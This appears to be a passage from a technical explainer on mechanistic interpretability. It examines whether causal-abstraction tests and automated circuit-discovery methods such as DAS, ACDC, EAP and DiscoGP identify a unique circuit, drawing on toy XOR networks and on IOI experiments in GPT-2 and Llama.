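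Researchers still disagree about how often the effect occurs in practice and whether a pathway that works only during a swap counts as part of the mechanism. Whether the pathway is normally active may not matter to someone who wants to control the model. But a circuit is supposed to explain how the model produces its answers in ordinary runs, and the MLP direction doesn't seem to do that. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version of the original paper published in 2024.

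### When the map can be anything

The rotations in DAS can find only variables that the network stores along straight directions, a restriction that isn't part of the definition of causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

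- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Every input leaves a different activation in each layer.
- In each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Suppose a network computes (a OR c) AND (b OR c). This always equals (a AND b) OR c, but the network never computes a AND b. Since each of the eight inputs produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation. The map can then compute a AND b itself and put the result in one coordinate and everything else in the others. After a swap, the map has to convert the new combination of coordinates back into an activation. It can use any activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, so every swap succeeds.

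Méloux and colleagues had already found that several algorithms can fit the same small network, but this result removes almost every limit on which algorithms fit. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could train one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for IOI. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, which determines the name to output. When the map was itself a neural network with eight layers, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The problem therefore extends to models that the theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

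The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the flexible map gave an almost perfect fit at every stage of training. A linear map's fit roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only once training was complete. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument.

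Testing the map on new material is useful because it can help detect memorization. The flexible map scored poorly when the test prompts used names absent from its training prompts, which suggests that it had memorized something about particular names. Testing it only on new combinations of familiar names would not have revealed this.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial result, but the conclusion then depends on whether the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of vectors and answer yes if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With a linear map, IIA for the two intermediate variables (whether each pair matches) fell sharply in the third layer, as if the network no longer kept them there, but with a flexible map it did not fall. The linear map may have missed a variable that was still present,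 or the flexible map may have reconstructed one that the network had stopped using. IIA can't distinguish these cases, so the answer depends on what the researcher assumes about how networks store information.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that an unrestricted map makes the test trivial, and connects the problem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. In defence of linear maps, it notes that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations. This is some evidence for assuming linearity, but it is weaker because researchers have mostly used linear maps in their searches.

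### False features with linear maps

Even if language models store every variable linearly, a linear map can find a variable that the model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. It then imagines adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping in the activation from "The woman next to the counter" could then make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are" instead of "is". Judged by IIA, the model would appear to follow a rule that women take plural verbs.

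Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they often already contain directions that separate inputs by a property the task doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found such parasite features in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Unlike the dormant direction in the earlier argument, the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary runs, so checking for dormant directions is not enough. It would also help to test an algorithm that the model plainly doesn't run. If that algorithm passes too, passing is weak evidence for a plausible one.

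### States that ordinary inputs don't produce

In the "apple" example, the swap produced the activation (0, 1), which no sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later parts of the model, or "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway.

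In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to measure how easily DAS makes this mistake. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and could become active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". When DAS was trained on a model whose planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successful swaps on this task got most of their effect from those pathways. Liu and Chen deliberately made the pathways strong, so these percentages show that DAS will use a hidden pathway if one is available, but not how often ordinary models contain one.

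On the pronoun task, rejecting swaps that produced activations far from any natural one was worse than guessing at catching false successes, because the swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced each neuron later in the network to stay within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified most of the false successes when single neurons left their normal range, but it was unreliable when the planted pathway used unusual combinations of normal values.

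In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons taking values outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions where the real signal probably lies. Hidden pathways may therefore be uncommon in ordinary searches, although this check would miss unusual combinations of individually normal values.

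Circuit tests also create unnatural states by mixing original and ablated activations, and later components may respond to this mixture in ways they never do in an ordinary run. A pathway can then look sufficient because the test activated it. Researchers still need such states to tell apart redundant circuits that match on every input.

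## How many circuits pass in networks small enough to check them all?

GPT-2 has too many connections for anyone to test every subset of them, but a computer can test all 262,144 subsets in a network with 18 connections. Méloux and colleagues trained very small multilayer perceptrons on logic gates such as XOR and listed every candidate explanation to see whether exactly one would pass the tests that interpretability researchers normally use. They found many that passed.

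### Every explanation of one XOR network

The circuit-first search kept every subset of the network that gave the right answers by itself, then listed the ways to read each one as a sequence of logic gates. A reading counted only if the neurons' activations consistently matched the values the gates should produce. The algorithm-first search started with a sequence of gates, tried every way of assigning its steps to parts of the network, and scored each assignment by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

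One XOR network had 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect assignments across two candidate algorithms, so at least one of them fits the network in 80 or more ways.

XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the tests covered all four combinations, so these numbers can't be the result of testing too few inputs. Either the network can compute XOR in several ways, or the tests pass circuits that should fail.

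### The same count by hand

An invented network with simpler numbers shows how such counts arise. It has three neurons, each connected to both inputs. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0.

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$\text{output} = h_1 - 5h_2 - 5h_3$$

A positive output counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Full network | $h_1$ and $h_2$ only |
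|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −8 | −3 |

The first neuron counts how many inputs are 1. The other two become active only when both inputs are 1, and either is enough to push the output below zero.

A circuit can omit a neuron or connect it to $x_1$, $x_2$, or both. That gives four options for each of the three neurons and $4^3 = 64$ circuits, of which seven pass. One is the whole network, and two are the pairs $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_1, h_3\}$. Each of the other four adds the third neuron to one of these pairs but connects it to only one input. For example, $h_3$ connected only to $x_1$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, which is 0 on every XOR input, so adding it to $\{h_1, h_2\}$ doesn't change the output.

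So seven circuits pass, but only two have no useless parts, and those two do the same calculation with different neurons. A count such as 85 could include many circuits with useless parts.

The number of readings can be inflated too. To call a neuron a logic gate, we must decide which of its activations stand for 0 and which for 1. The neuron $h_1$ is an OR gate if every value above 0 stands for 1, but an AND gate if only the value 2 does. The AND reading fails the consistency test for the circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$, because $h_2$ is also AND and no gate can produce XOR from two copies of AND. The OR reading works, since XOR means "OR but not AND".

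We could also reverse the labels of $h_1$, so that a high value stands for 0 and the neuron becomes NOR. Reversing the labels of $h_2$ likewise turns it from AND into NAND. The circuit then has four consistent readings, which all describe the same steps in different notation. Some of the 535.8 readings per circuit may differ only in this way, so the average is a poor estimate of how many different algorithms fit.

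### Wider networks, more gates and more noise

More explanations passed as Méloux and colleagues made the networks wider. In the circuit-first search, the median number rose from 38 for the narrowest networks to 910,000 for the widest. In the algorithm-first search, it rose from 8 to 3,700.

Wider networks also have far more candidates. A network with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of two neurons has 10 connections, which make 1,024 subsets. With four neurons in each hidden layer, it has 28 connections and about 268 million subsets. The share of candidates that pass could therefore fall even as the number that pass rises. A smaller share would do little to help someone who wants a single answer, because a search that stops at the first passing circuit could stop at any of a larger number of circuits.

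Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations that passed. One plausible reason is that they have fewer spare neurons. In the invented network, $h_3$ is a spare copy of $h_2$. If the network needed $h_3$ for another gate, training would probably make it differ from $h_2$, and $\{h_1, h_3\}$ might stop passing. Language models learn a great many tasks, so they could be less ambiguous than a network of the same width trained only on XOR. But they are also much wider, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

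Méloux and colleagues also added noise during training and trained networks for longer. The ambiguity persisted in both cases, as it did in the networks that learned several gates.

They then studied a network that classifies digits, found 3,209 circuits that passed, and inferred that the problem isn't confined to logic gates. The inference is reasonable, but the digit result is harder to interpret than the XOR result. The XOR circuits could be tested on every possible input, but nobody can test every possible image of a digit, so some of the 3,209 circuits might fail on images outside the test set.

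### How much of the ambiguity comes from the test

The XOR circuits had to match only the final 0 or 1. For inputs 1 and 1, the whole invented network outputs −8 and $\{h_1, h_2\}$ outputs −3, and both count as 0. If a circuit's output had to be within 1 of the whole network's, only the whole network would pass. This would remove the ambiguity, but a "circuit" that leaves nothing out doesn't explain the network. A researcher has to decide how much the size of the output matters, as with the margins in the "apple" example.

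The circuits were also tested by deletion, which is a form of zero ablation. Replacing the removed units' activations with values other than zero can change the count. The average of $h_3$ over the four inputs is 0.25, so replacing $h_3$ with its average always subtracts 1.25 from the output. On inputs 0 and 1, the circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ then gives 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which counts as 0 and is wrong. The same happens to $\{h_1, h_3\}$, so both circuits pass under deletion but fail under mean ablation. With other weights they could pass under both, so the effect on Méloux's counts could be large or small.

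Restricting the readings to logic gates excludes some readings and introduces others. The most natural description of $h_1$ is that it adds its inputs, but this isn't a candidate because no logic gate outputs 2. Allowing arithmetic would add readings like this one. Some gate readings, however, exist only because someone has to choose a cutoff between "0" and "1" for activations that vary continuously.

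The most obvious limit is size. A network that has learned a four-row table may have little in common with a language model, and the counts can't predict how many circuits GPT-2 has for a task. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a circuit which passes the standard tests must be the only one. These networks provide that counterexample under very favourable conditions, with every input tested and every candidate checked.

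### Trying to choose between two circuits

If several circuits pass, better tests might still pick out one of them. The 2026 blog series "Which Circuit is it?" tries this on small networks like Méloux's. The researchers trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The neurons used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Several sets of neurons reproduced all four answers, and many of these sets were not subsets of one another. That doesn't prove they work differently, since two circuits can share the neurons that matter and each include different unnecessary ones. The researchers numbered the sets and, to keep the comparison manageable, began with the most fully connected version of each. Circuits 34 and 44 did best. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports the last test used to compare them.

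| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the inputs | No clear winner |
| Use inputs far outside the normal range | No clear winner |
| Change neurons inside the circuit, within their normal range | 34 follows the full network slightly more closely |
| Push neurons inside the circuit far outside their range | Most circuits pass |
| Change neurons outside the circuit, within their normal range | Both pass |
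| Push neurons outside the circuit far outside their range | Every circuit fails |
| Swap activations between inputs: sufficiency and necessity | Several circuits score perfectly |
| Swap activations between inputs: completeness and independence | 34 scores highest |

Noise made every circuit disagree with the full network on some inputs, but it didn't clearly separate the two leading circuits. The invented network shows how this can happen. On the noisy inputs 1 and 0.2, the full network outputs −0.8, while $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_1, h_3\}$ both output 0.2. These two circuits give the same output on every input because $h_2$ and $h_3$ are copies.

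The nearest XOR input here is (1, 0), which should produce 1, so the two circuits are right and the full network is wrong. The researchers also saw circuits outperform their full network on some noisy inputs. Such a circuit may compute XOR better than the network does, but it explains the network less well on those inputs.

Inputs outside the normal range didn't separate circuits 34 and 44 either. These were stretched versions of the ordinary inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), where the answer should still be 1.

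The rankings became less stable when the researchers trained the full network with less noise. The original training had added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the inputs. When they reduced the standard deviation to 0.001, the two leading circuits were 44 and 47. Circuit 44 did better with noise, while circuit 47 did better on inputs outside the normal range.

Training with almost no noise fixes the network's outputs at the four XOR inputs but leaves them largely unconstrained elsewhere, so two circuits can agree at those four points and behave very differently at others. The researchers suggest that tests based only on inputs and outputs are more informative the closer the full network is to the ideal rule, though they saw this pattern in a toy setting and say it needs more study. If it holds generally, such tests may tell us little about language models, which often have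 no exact rule to approximate.

Changing activations inside the network gave circuit 34 a small lead. Pushing its own neurons to extreme values did not help distinguish the circuits, probably because tanh keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1. Once the output is near either limit, pushing harder barely changes it, so nearly all circuits respond alike.

Extreme changes to neurons outside the circuits made every candidate circuit fail, so neurons that a circuit leaves out can still affect the answer. How much this counts against a circuit is debatable, because the network never produces such extreme values on ordinary inputs. A simple average over the four kinds of intervention favoured circuit 34, but the researchers didn't consider the gap large enough to be decisive.

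The last tests use denoising and noising. The researchers divided the network into the circuit and everything else (its "environment"), and copied the activations of one or the other between a clean run and a corrupted run. Denoising the circuit tests whether it is sufficient, and noising it tests whether it is necessary. Patching the environment instead gives two further scores:

- The circuit is complete if clean activations from the environment fail to restore the answer in the corrupted run.
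- It is independent if corrupted activations from the environment leave the answer intact in the clean run.

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but they can give different results because neurons that aren't overwritten still respond to the ones before them. In the sufficiency test, clean values from the circuit can affect the environment's second-layer neurons, while in the independence test, corrupted values from the environment can affect the circuit's second-layer neurons. Necessity and completeness can differ for the same reason.

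Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency (whether the circuit could produce the answer) and necessity (whether damaging it destroyed the answer). Circuit 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence, which makes it the best supported candidate. A researcher who had tested only sufficiency and necessity would have had no reason to prefer it.

Even then, "circuit 34" is a set of neurons that can be wired in several ways. The researchers returned to the versions with fewer connections and found that the top ones all scored the same, although some were not contained in others. This tie may be due more to the test than to the network. If the test copies the activations of whole neurons, two wirings of the same neurons produce identical swaps and must score the same. Patching individual connections, as Wang and colleagues did with path patching, might distinguish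 them. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* proposes examining the network's weights instead of its activations.

The tests reduced but did not remove the ambiguity in a network with four hidden neurons and four ideal inputs. The comparison covers only one task and two training conditions, so we can't tell whether completeness and independence would usually pick out a single set of neurons.

### When fewer circuits pass

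*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) looks for the conditions that produce many equivalent circuits. It also uses small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, and varies their design and training. Networks with larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with Méloux's result.

Methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. These included L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them towards zero, and orthogonalization, which makes sets of weights point in directions at right angles to each other. One might have expected a stronger association, because a network with few working connections has fewer ways to form alternative circuits. On this evidence, researchers can't rely on sparse training to leave only one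 circuit.

Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to "one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits". The invented network illustrates how one pathway can have several circuits. All seven of its passing circuits subtract a signal for "both inputs are 1" from a count of the inputs that are 1, so they could be described as seven circuits for one pathway. Researchers who found different circuits among the seven would disagree about which neurons matter but agree about how the network computes XOR.

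Simple tasks might allow more redundancy because a single neuron can be enough to compute them. For example, one neuron can compute AND. If three neurons each do so and any one of them can set the output, all seven non-empty groups of neurons pass. A single neuron of this kind can't compute XOR, and only three of the seven groups pass in the invented network.

Méloux's networks had fewer valid explanations when they learned several gates, which fits the same pattern if learning more gates counts as a more complex task. However, adding gates gives the network more functions to divide among its neurons, while a single gate can be harder because it needs more steps. Both changes could leave fewer spare components, but a network might be affected by only one of them.

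If language models follow the same pattern, redundancy should be greatest in the simple tasks researchers tend to study, such as completing a sentence with one of two names.

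## Do rival circuits also exist in trained language models?

Researchers can't test every circuit in GPT-2, as they did with the XOR networks, but they can run a search many times and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small and found circuits that solve the same task but share few edges. The strength of this evidence for rival mechanisms depends partly on how the searches choose edges.

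### How automatic searches work

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the search program ACDC. The researcher supplies a set of task prompts, a set of altered prompts and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces what the edge carries with its value on an altered prompt, and it removes the edge for good if

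$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge, and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the predictions. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Each of ACDC's decisions depends on the edges it has already removed, so the order matters when a model has redundant parts. Suppose edges A and B can each supply the answer. If ACDC reaches A first, it removes A because B still supplies the answer. It then keeps B, because removing B as well would break the answer. If ACDC reaches B first, it keeps A instead. Conmy and colleagues noted that the order affected one of their results.

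ACDC is slow because it requires a new run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference in activation between the normal and altered prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are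 1, 0 and 0, which average to 1/3. Multiplying this by the difference of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP choose all the edges together by training a mask, which gives each edge an adjustable number that controls whether it is on or off. Gradient descent tunes these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed, to find a small set of edges that still does the task. Edge Pruning replaces the values on switched-off edges with averages or with activations from altered prompts. DiscoGP replaces them with zeros, and its training also favours circuits whose removal makes the model fail. DiscoGP calls the result a "sheaf" because it has to work with nothing else running, but it is still a circuit in the sense used so far.

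### Two circuits for the IOI task

Chen and colleagues added a penalty to DiscoGP that pushes each new search away from edges that earlier searches used. The quantity that training minimizes becomes

$$T + aS + bW + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

The first three terms are the usual ones in DiscoGP. $T$ is high when the circuit does the task badly, $S$ when it has many edges, and $W$ when the model still works without the circuit. In the last term, $R$ is the set of edges already used, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, and $l_e$ is the adjustable number for edge $e$. The function $\sigma$ converts $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1 that is higher when the edge is more likely to be on. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight their terms. The last term penalizes reusing an edge but doesn't forbid it, so a sufficiently useful edge can appear in several circuits.

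With this method, Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the IOI task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. They tested only prompts on which the full model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and both circuits did the same on every prompt. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%.

The two circuits share about twice as many edges as two random circuits of these sizes would, which is about 46, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. This pair also had the lowest overlap they found. When they ran DiscoGP twice without the penalty, changing only the random starting values, the overlap was 18.5%.

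The two circuits differ mostly in how they connect the same nodes. One uses 68% of the graph's nodes and the other 73%, with an overlap of 64%. Each keeps fewer than 4% of the edges, but a circuit that runs through about 70% of the nodes hardly locates the behaviour in a small part of the model.

### More circuits, tasks and methods

The researchers then collected 20 circuits for each task and counted the edges that all 20 shared. They also reran other search methods on the IOI task with small changes that shouldn't matter.

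| Search on the IOI task | What changed between runs | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with the penalty | Random values and edges to avoid | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.6% |
| DiscoGP without it | Random values | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| ACDC, resampling | Order of heads within each layer | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.8% |
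| ACDC, zero ablation | Order of heads within each layer | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the two names | Random values | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the full output | Random values | 226 | 787 | 499 | 97.0% |

Finding only 11 shared edges out of 7,382 is less striking than it sounds, because an edge counts as shared only if all 20 searches find it. Suppose a model had a real core of 1,000 edges and each search had an 80% chance of finding any given one. The chance that all 20 searches would find it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so only about 12 of the 1,000 would appear in every circuit. Any two of those circuits would still have an overlap of about 67%. The actual pairs overlap far less, so imperfect searching of this kind can't explain the result.

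The circuits overlap more than random selections would. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would together cover about 14,300 edges, roughly twice as many as the real ones did, and would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20. DiscoGP seems to draw on a limited pool of useful edges, but that pool is much larger than any single circuit.

ACDC's circuits changed when Chen and colleagues reordered the attention heads within each layer, even though their order is arbitrary. With resampling, about half of an average circuit appeared in every run. EAP's circuits changed when the prompts used different names, and they differed more as the researchers kept more edges. These circuits did the task poorly, so they are weaker evidence that different circuits can each do the task well.

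The other GPT-2 tasks were docstring completion and several grammar tests, such as continuing "Margaret is describing" with "herself" instead of "himself". On each task, the penalty produced two circuits that overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and were at least 91% accurate. In Pythia-160M, sets of 20 circuits shared between 4 and 87 edges, but their average accuracy was only 80% to 93%, so they are less convincing rivals.

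### A circuit with three edges

The 11 edges common to the IOI circuits still gave the right name on over 90% of prompts when everything else was zero. Chen and colleagues tried the smaller subsets of these 11 and found a circuit of just three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. It is a single chain:

- from the input to the MLP in layer 0
- from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, which determines what the head copies
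- from head 10.7 to the output

Head 10.7 is a surprising part of a circuit that gets the right answer, because Wang and colleagues had classified it as a negative name mover, a head that attends to the right name and lowers that name's score.

The wiring suggests an explanation, which Chen and colleagues neither offer nor test. The circuit sets to zero the inputs that determine where head 10.7 attends. Without them, nothing distinguishes one position from another, so the head should attend equally to every token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" should get twice the attention. If the head still lowers the score of whatever it attends to, it would lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary". That would help the circuit favor "Mary", the right answer, whereas in ordinary runs the head lowers the right answer's score.

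Researchers could check this with the prompts in which Wang and colleagues repeated both names. Both names then appear equally often, so the three-edge circuit should do little better than chance. The full model still scored the right name higher on about 77% of those prompts.

Chen and colleagues use the three-edge circuit to argue that even a small core is dispensable. When they removed one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed between 99.8% and 99.9%. Removing any two lowered it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three gave 31.2%. These figures are odd for edges in series, because cutting any one edge should already break the chain. The MLP and the head also send information elsewhere, so further cuts could have some effect, but it is hard to see why removing any pair should do almost exactly the same damage as removing all three. An accuracy of 31% is also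 well below chance, so the damaged model usually ranked the wrong name higher.

Neither the main text nor the appendices explain the pattern. The main text also describes the single-edge test as taking place within the three-edge circuit, where removing any edge would cut the only path, but according to the table of results, the rest of the model was left intact. The near-identical figures could come from an error or an unreported detail of the procedure, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on them until someone repeats the test.

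A circuit for the whole IOI task seems to need the core. Removing the core's three edges from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, and DiscoGP couldn't find a circuit above 80% when Chen and colleagues barred all three. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately. They conclude that the core seemed essential only because they had treated IOI as one task.

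But splitting the prompts also makes the task easier. If the answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can output the first name without detecting that the other name is repeated. The circuits that avoid the core may therefore solve a simpler problem. Testing each circuit on prompts with the opposite name order would help show whether it does.

### Finding a circuit or building one

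Training a mask may produce a solution that the model itself doesn't use, assembled from the model's parts. In earlier work on image recognition, researchers trained masks on networks with random weights and found subnetworks that classified images well. Since the weights were random, the ability came from choosing which connections to keep. DiscoGP can set over 30,000 switches in GPT-2, and in the three-edge circuit, its choices seem to have given an attention head a function it doesn't have in the full model.

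Chen and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is the same search on GPT-2 with random weights. If DiscoGP found equally small and accurate circuits there, its success on the trained model would be poor evidence about what training had produced. The results they label "Random Init" come from the trained GPT-2, with only the mask's starting values randomized.

They have some evidence that the chosen edges matter to the model. When they removed either of the two IOI circuits and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to chance. However, removing one circuit leaves 93% of the other in place. If the two worked independently, like the circuits in the side-by-side model, the remaining one should still give the answer. It may fail because it has lost the 96 edges they share, or because the rest of the model interferes with it.

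The shared edges could account for the whole drop. In Chen and colleagues' results, removing the three-edge core alone brings the full model below chance. A circuit that contains the core could therefore pass this test even if most of its other edges were unimportant in ordinary runs.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that the rival circuits are all active in normal operation, which would distinguish them from backup heads that take over after damage. Their main test can't establish this, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the model set to zero. The test does show that GPT-2's components can do the task when connected in many ways. Researchers would have to disable the circuits separately and together in the full model to show that GPT-2 uses several of them at once.

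ACDC doesn't train a mask, and its circuits also changed between runs, so the trained mask can't be the only source of variation. But ACDC's circuits had much more in common under resampling than under zero ablation, so part of the variation probably depends on how drastically the researcher disables the rest of the model.

### What the circuits have to match

Chen and colleagues count an IOI answer as correct if the right name has a higher probability than the wrong one. A circuit therefore passes even if the right name is only slightly more probable, or if some unrelated word is more probable than either name. Many different circuits could meet such a loose standard.

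Chen and colleagues compared two training objectives for Edge Pruning. When they trained it to choose between the two names, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064. When they trained it to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 0.340. For docstring completion, it rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

They see the higher figures as only apparent stability, because matching the full output requires edges unrelated to the task. That may be part of the reason, but the stricter target also rules out circuits that choose the right name while distorting the model's other predictions, which is desirable if the aim is to explain the model. Even the stricter target doesn't produce a single circuit, since two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.34 share only about half their edges.

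### How much circuits change with the data and settings

Researchers can see circuits vary without adding a special penalty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much the circuit changes when the sample or the method changes.

They first measured every edge's effect on every prompt by direct intervention, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the same effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise of its own.

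Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but if the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts is still uncertain by about 10%. That hardly matters for an edge far above the cutoff, but an edge near the cutoff can easily be in the circuit for one sample of prompts and out for another.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 versions of each dataset by randomly sampling its prompts with replacement (bootstrapping). They ran EAP-IG on each version and compared the resulting circuits. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

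| Model | Task | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-than | 0.33 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 75% |

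The Llama circuits for IOI and subject–verb agreement disagree with the model on most prompts, so their variation shows that the search is unreliable, but not that Llama has several good circuits. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement isn't very informative either, because EAP-IG returned only one edge with its default settings. Many of the other circuits had fewer than 30 edges, so small differences change the overlap a lot. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 0.75.

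The circuits varied less when the researchers generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Average overlaps were 0.79 and 0.80, compared with 0.56 for bootstrapping. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. However, the averages cover different tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. In the settings common to all three tests, the overlaps were about 0.75 for new datasets, 0.80 for paraphrases and 0.43 for bootstrapping. Circuits from bootstrap samples should vary about as much as circuits from fresh samples of the same size, so the original and generated datasets may differ in some other way. The Llama-3.2-1B circuits for IOI support this, since their error fell from 66% to 15% with the new datasets.

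Changing the search settings can also change the circuit found, even with the same prompts. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of five and 20 edges. These shared only one edge but had errors of 10% and 11%. This is better evidence of rivals than the Llama results, because both circuits agree with the model on about nine prompts in ten. The result was similar for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, where a 10-edge and a 28-edge circuit shared three edges and had errors of 20% and 19%.

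Méloux and colleagues also varied how much they altered the prompts, by adding random noise of different strengths to the token embeddings. In GPT-2, the similarity between circuits was least predictable at a noise strength of about 0.2. Searches with weak and strong noise can pick out different parts of the model, because they test how the model responds to different amounts of damage.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers rerun their circuit search on bootstrapped data and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits and how much the error varies. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, test alternatives, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under certain settings. In their view, researchers who add noise to the prompts should try several noise levels. They also suggest that a search could eventually return a probability distribution over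 circuits instead of a single circuit.

Their overlap measure counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core if the unimportant edges around it vary. They suggest weighting edges by importance to check for such a core. A bootstrap can also make a circuit look more certain than it is, because a search that always finds the same one of two redundant pathways would produce perfect overlap.

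## Do different circuits give different explanations, and when does it matter?

Two circuits can differ in their edges and still describe the same computation, as the passing circuits in the invented XOR network did. The low-overlap IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found could also describe the same computation, or they could work in different ways. Researchers can't tell which from edge overlap, so they have to compare what the circuits do.

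### Copying common and rare words

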